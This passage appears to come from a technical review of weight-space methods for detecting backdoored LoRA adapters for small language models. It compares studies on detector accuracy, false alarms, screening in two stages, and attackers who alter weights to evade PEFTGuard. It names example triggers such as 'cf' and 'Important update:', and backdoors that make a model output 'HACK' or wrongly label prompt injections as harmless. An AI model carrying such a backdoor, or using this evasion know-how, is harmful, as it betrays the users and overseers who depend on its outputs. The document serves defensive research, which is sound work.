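Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated a detector on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones for each of three models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind, and it classified all 100 correctly for every model. An earlier version of the work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reports 97% accuracy with less than 2% false alarms on 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B.

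No single statistic did this well. The table shows each one's AUC on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four projections.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

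The three shape statistics did better than the two size statistics on every model. Combining measures can work much better than using any one of them if their errors differ. For example, four independent measures with normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.80 each would reach an AUC of about 0.95 when combined optimally, and 20 such measures would exceed 0.999. Most of the 20 numbers here come from the same few singular values, so they are not independent and the gain from combining them should be smaller.

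The detector also caught backdoors that a defender could not have read directly from the weights. In Llama's output projection, the strongest output direction favoured the attacker's word, a form of "HACK", at poisoning rates of 3% and 5%, but usually not at 1%. The detector still made no mistakes on a test set covering the same range of rates, so its 20 statistics must contain evidence of a backdoor that is missing from the favoured words.

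The "new" adapters in this test were trained on different random samples of the same datasets. The poisoned ones used the same two triggers as in calibration, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", at the same poisoning rates. PEFTGuard's results suggest that a detector that scores perfectly on a familiar attack may do much worse on an unfamiliar one.

### Measuring how update sizes vary across sites

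Lelle tested 19 weight measures on 34 of the prompt-injection classifiers for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 4 clean and 30 poisoned. Measures based on the size of the updates worked best, and spectral concentration was close to useless.

The size of an update here is its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of one entry and allows a fair comparison between matrices of different dimensions. The best measure was the standard deviation of these sizes across all 196 insertion sites. The table compares it with some of the other measures and shows the same measures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for which Lelle had 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters.

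| Measure | AUC, 1.5B | AUC, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of update sizes across sites | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Average size, feed-forward sites | 0.992 | 0.697 |
| Average size, all sites | 0.983 | 0.684 |
| Average entropy, feed-forward sites | 0.917 | 0.658 |
| Average entropy, all sites | 0.808 | 0.658 |
| Spectral concentration measures | 0.52–0.64 | 0.70 or less |

The spread increases when the largest updates grow more than the others. If three updates have sizes 1, 2 and 3, their standard deviation is 0.82. If only the largest grows, to 3.3, the average rises by 5% and the standard deviation by 15%. Poisoning had a similar but smaller effect in the 1.5B adapters, raising the average size by about 1.7% and the spread by about 4.4%. The gate and up projections already had the largest updates, and those updates grew the most.

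The two groups were close despite the perfect AUC. The highest spread among the clean adapters was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest among the poisoned ones was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, a difference of about 1%. This gap is only about a third of the clean adapters' range, although Lelle describes it as roughly ten times the variation among them.

The 1.5B result is unlikely to be due to chance. A measure unrelated to poisoning would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of perfectly separating the 4 unpoisoned adapters from the 30 poisoned ones, in either direction. Even with 19 measures to choose from, it is very unlikely that any would do so by luck. This calculation treats the adapters as independent, although the 30 poisoned ones shared three random seeds.

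#### Other models and ranks

On the 7B model, the spreads of the clean and poisoned adapters overlapped almost completely, and 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters fell below the highest clean value. The random seed affected the spread more than poisoning did. Adapters trained with seed 1 had spreads between 5.73 and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, whether or not they were poisoned, while those trained with seed 42 had spreads between 6.23 and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵.

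On the 1.5B model, the average effect of poisoning was 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, about 4 times the standard deviation among clean adapters (1.1 × 10⁻⁶). On the 7B model, the effect shrank to 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ and the standard deviation grew to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the effect was only about a quarter of the standard deviation. Testing more clean adapters would give a more accurate estimate of the variation among them but would not reduce it.

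The backdoors were at least as effective on the larger model, so weak attacks don't explain the weak signal. Lelle suggests that the 7B model starts out closer to being able to do the task and therefore needs smaller updates.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the spread again separated clean from poisoned adapters poorly, with an AUC of 0.56, while the average size separated them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. The perfect score is weak evidence because there were only three adapters of each kind. With groups that small, a useless measure would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. We would expect about two of 19 such measures to do so by chance, though related measures would tend to give similar results.

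The threshold from rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Within each of those two ranks, the spread still separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, though again with only three of each. The adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so a defender could keep a separate threshold for each rank, but they would need clean adapters of every rank to set them.

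#### Combining weights with probes

Lelle also combined the spread with the test that puts candidate trigger phrases in front of prompts. The combined detector flags an adapter if either test does. On the 1.5B model, the phrase test missed up to six weakly backdoored adapters when its list contained no RFC citations. The spread caught all six, so the combined detector caught every poisoned adapter whichever list it used.

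The spread alone had already flagged all 30 poisoned adapters, so adding the phrase test could not improve detection in this experiment. The test could only help explain a flag by indicating what the adapter responds to. On the 7B model, however, the spread contributed nothing, and the defender had to rely on the phrase test.

Flagging an adapter when either test flags it also raises the false alarm rate. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of clean adapters and the errors were independent, the combination would wrongly flag 9.75%. Lelle had four clean adapters, too few to measure an increase of that size.

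### Why the two studies disagree about concentration

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues present concentration in a few directions as the signature of a poisoned adapter. Lelle considers this hypothesis "decisively rejected". They disagree partly because they count different things as concentration.

Spectral concentration measures only the strongest direction's share, and entropy can fall while that share stays the same. The singular values 4, 3, 2, 1 and 4, 4, 1, 1 both have a concentration of 0.40, but their entropies are 1.28 and 1.19, because the second list is more concentrated in its top two directions. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, poisoning lowered entropy, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.92. The poisoned updates were therefore somewhat more concentrated after all, in several directions instead of one.

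The other study's AUCs are also less direct evidence for concentration than they appear. Whether a high or low value of a statistic indicates a backdoor can differ between models, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC. A value of 0.83 for concentration shows that the two groups differ, but not, by itself, which is more concentrated.

With only 4 clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, the AUC of a useless measure would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.16. AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64 are what we would expect from a useless measure, but a moderately useful one could also produce 0.64, so there are too few data to reject the hypothesis decisively.

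Differences between the adapters probably account for much of the rest. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained only the attention projections in one layer, so four matrices had to hold everything the adapter learned. Lelle's adapters could spread the same learning over 196 matrices. If a backdoor raised concentration from 0.2 to 0.4 in 10 of those matrices and left the rest unchanged, the average over all 196 would rise by only 0.01.

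The choice of layer also affects how easily poisoned adapters can be told from clean ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters on other layers and combined several measures of this separation into one score. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. The scores are relative, so 0.07 does not mean that detection at layer 9 was no better than guessing. They do suggest that averaging over every layer could dilute a signal from the later ones. Changing the rank at layer 21 had less effect, with scores of 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32.

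The two studies also covered different kinds of matrices. In Lelle's adapters, the feed-forward updates grew more than the attention updates, and their entropy dropped more clearly. The single-layer adapters had no feed-forward updates to measure.

The backdoors also produced different outputs. An adapter that learns to write "HACK" has to produce a word that its ordinary task rarely uses, which could require a strong new output direction. A prompt-injection classifier already needs a direction for the answer "harmless", and its backdoor can reuse that direction. If so, concentration would be a good sign of only some backdoors. Neither study varied only the output, so this explanation is untested.

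The size of the updates may have been informative in Lelle's study but not in the other because Lelle's clean adapters were more alike. All of Lelle's adapters had the same task and training settings, so the spread varied by less than 3% among the clean ones, and an increase of a few per cent was noticeable. The clean adapters in the other study covered eight datasets, and update sizes could vary far more between datasets than between clean and poisoned versions of the same adapter.

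### Whether the detectors recognise backdoors

A detector can separate clean from poisoned adapters perfectly because of some difference other than the backdoor, most obviously the training task. If all the clean adapters wrote code and all the poisoned ones answered questions, the detector could learn to recognise the task instead.

Sun and colleagues avoided this by drawing the training data for clean and poisoned adapters from the same datasets. Lelle also avoided it by including the same 546 clean examples in every adapter's training data. It is less clear whether Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did, because they name the datasets behind their clean adapters but give only the triggers and poisoning rates for the poisoned ones.

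The results still rule out the possibility that the poisoned adapters all came from one of the four datasets behind the clean test adapters and the detector recognised only that dataset's task. Such a detector would also have flagged the 12 or 13 clean adapters trained on the same dataset, but the actual detector flagged none. If the poisoned adapters came from a different dataset, or had a different amount of training, that difference could account for part of the perfect score.

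Even when the task is the same, poisoned data differ from clean data in more than the trigger. They contain wrong labels, harmful answers or an unusual word. These could affect the weights whether or not the adapter learned to connect them with the trigger.

Lelle's figures suggest that this happens. Adapters trained on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples all exceeded the 1.5B threshold, although backdoors trained on so few examples worked at most 1.7% of the time. The adapter trained on 5 had a spread of 1.101 × 10⁻⁴, higher than the average for adapters trained on 15 or 20, whose backdoors worked much more often. A stronger backdoor therefore did not always produce a larger spread. In one of PEFTGuard's tests, the poisoned adapters also varied widely in how often their backdoors worked, and the classifier identified all of them.

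A detector that responds to odd training data could find failed attacks, which a repository's operators might want to know about, but it could also flag an adapter from an honest developer whose dataset contains labelling mistakes. Researchers could check for this by training two extra groups of adapters, one on the same wrong answers without the trigger and the other on correct answers with the trigger. A detector of backdoors should flag neither group.

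A higher learning rate or more training steps could also easily change the size of an update by more than the 1% that separated Lelle's two groups. Users who download an adapter often don't know its training settings, so they can't be sure they have a suitable clean adapter to compare it with.

### What a perfect score says about false alarms

When a detector raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, its true false-alarm rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent clean adapters is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

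f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, the limit is 5.8%, so the perfect results of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues are compatible with a detector that wrongly flags almost 6% of clean adapters on a given model. The same limit applies to missed backdoors, since there were also 50 poisoned adapters. For Lelle's four clean adapters, the limit is 53%, and this understates the uncertainty because the threshold came from those same four.

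The limit holds only for adapters like those in the test. The 50 clean test adapters were trained on two sets of general instructions, one of arithmetic problems and one of reading comprehension. None was trained for coding or sentiment classification, although the calibration set included adapters for both. A clean adapter that only chooses between two labels might need few output directions, so its update might look unusually concentrated.

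False alarms matter because most adapters in a repository are presumably clean. Suppose a repository screens 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are poisoned, with a detector that catches 97% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones:

- It flags 97 of the 100 poisoned adapters.
- It flags 2% of the 99,900 clean adapters, which is 1,998.
- Of the 2,095 adapters flagged, 97 are poisoned, or 4.6%.

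The two rates are close to those in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, but the 97% there is accuracy on clean and poisoned adapters together. If that figure covers all 500 adapters, the detector made 15 mistakes. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the 400 clean adapters, which is at most 7, so it must have missed at least 8 of the 100 poisoned ones. Lowering the detection rate from 97% to 92% only slightly reduces the share of flagged adapters that are poisoned, to 4.4%, while the number of clean adapters affects that share much more.

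The result depends heavily on how common poisoned adapters are, which nobody knows. For the same detector:

| Share of adapters that are poisoned | Share of flagged adapters that are poisoned |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

A flagged adapter is therefore more likely to be poisoned if the defender already had reason to suspect it, such as a user complaint. In the 1-in-1,000 case, a flag still raises the chance that the adapter is poisoned from 0.1% to 4.6%, but deleting every flagged adapter would remove about 20 clean ones for each poisoned one.

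In that case, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flagged adapters to be poisoned. To show that a detector achieves this rate, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm.

### Screening in two stages

A repository could run a test that takes little compute on every adapter and a more compute-intensive one on those it flags. In the same example, the second test would have to examine 2,095 adapters instead of 100,000. If it caught 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones, the final list would contain about 87 poisoned and 40 clean adapters, making it 69% poisoned. However, the two tests together would miss 13 of the 100 poisoned adapters, compared with 3 for the first test alone.

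This calculation assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. If unusual but legitimate tasks tended to trigger false alarms on both, many more than 40 clean adapters would remain. Lelle found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the spread of update sizes and the results of the phrase test, but most of the adapters were poisoned, so this mainly shows that both measures tended to rise with poisoning. Finding out whether the tests share false alarms would require comparing their results on clean adapters alone.

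Companies have started to develop this kind of screening. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), a November blog post, announces a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. The post is the security company's account of its own method. To judge any two-stage system, a defender would need the false-alarm rates of each stage and of both together on a varied set of clean adapters.

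### Attackers who know about the detector

The main detection results all come from poisoned adapters whose makers did not try to hide them from the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state this assumption. They expect that making the weights look more ordinary would weaken the backdoor, but they did not measure this effect.

Sun and colleagues tested whether altering poisoned adapters after training could fool PEFTGuard. Random changes never did, but changes designed to evade detection sometimes succeeded, though they also weakened the backdoor. One kind evaded detection every time and left ordinary accuracy at about 97%, but it cut the backdoor's average success rate from nearly 100% to about 46%. These tests provide little evidence about an attacker who takes the detector into account during training, which is possible under the usual threat model because the attacker controls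 the whole training procedure.
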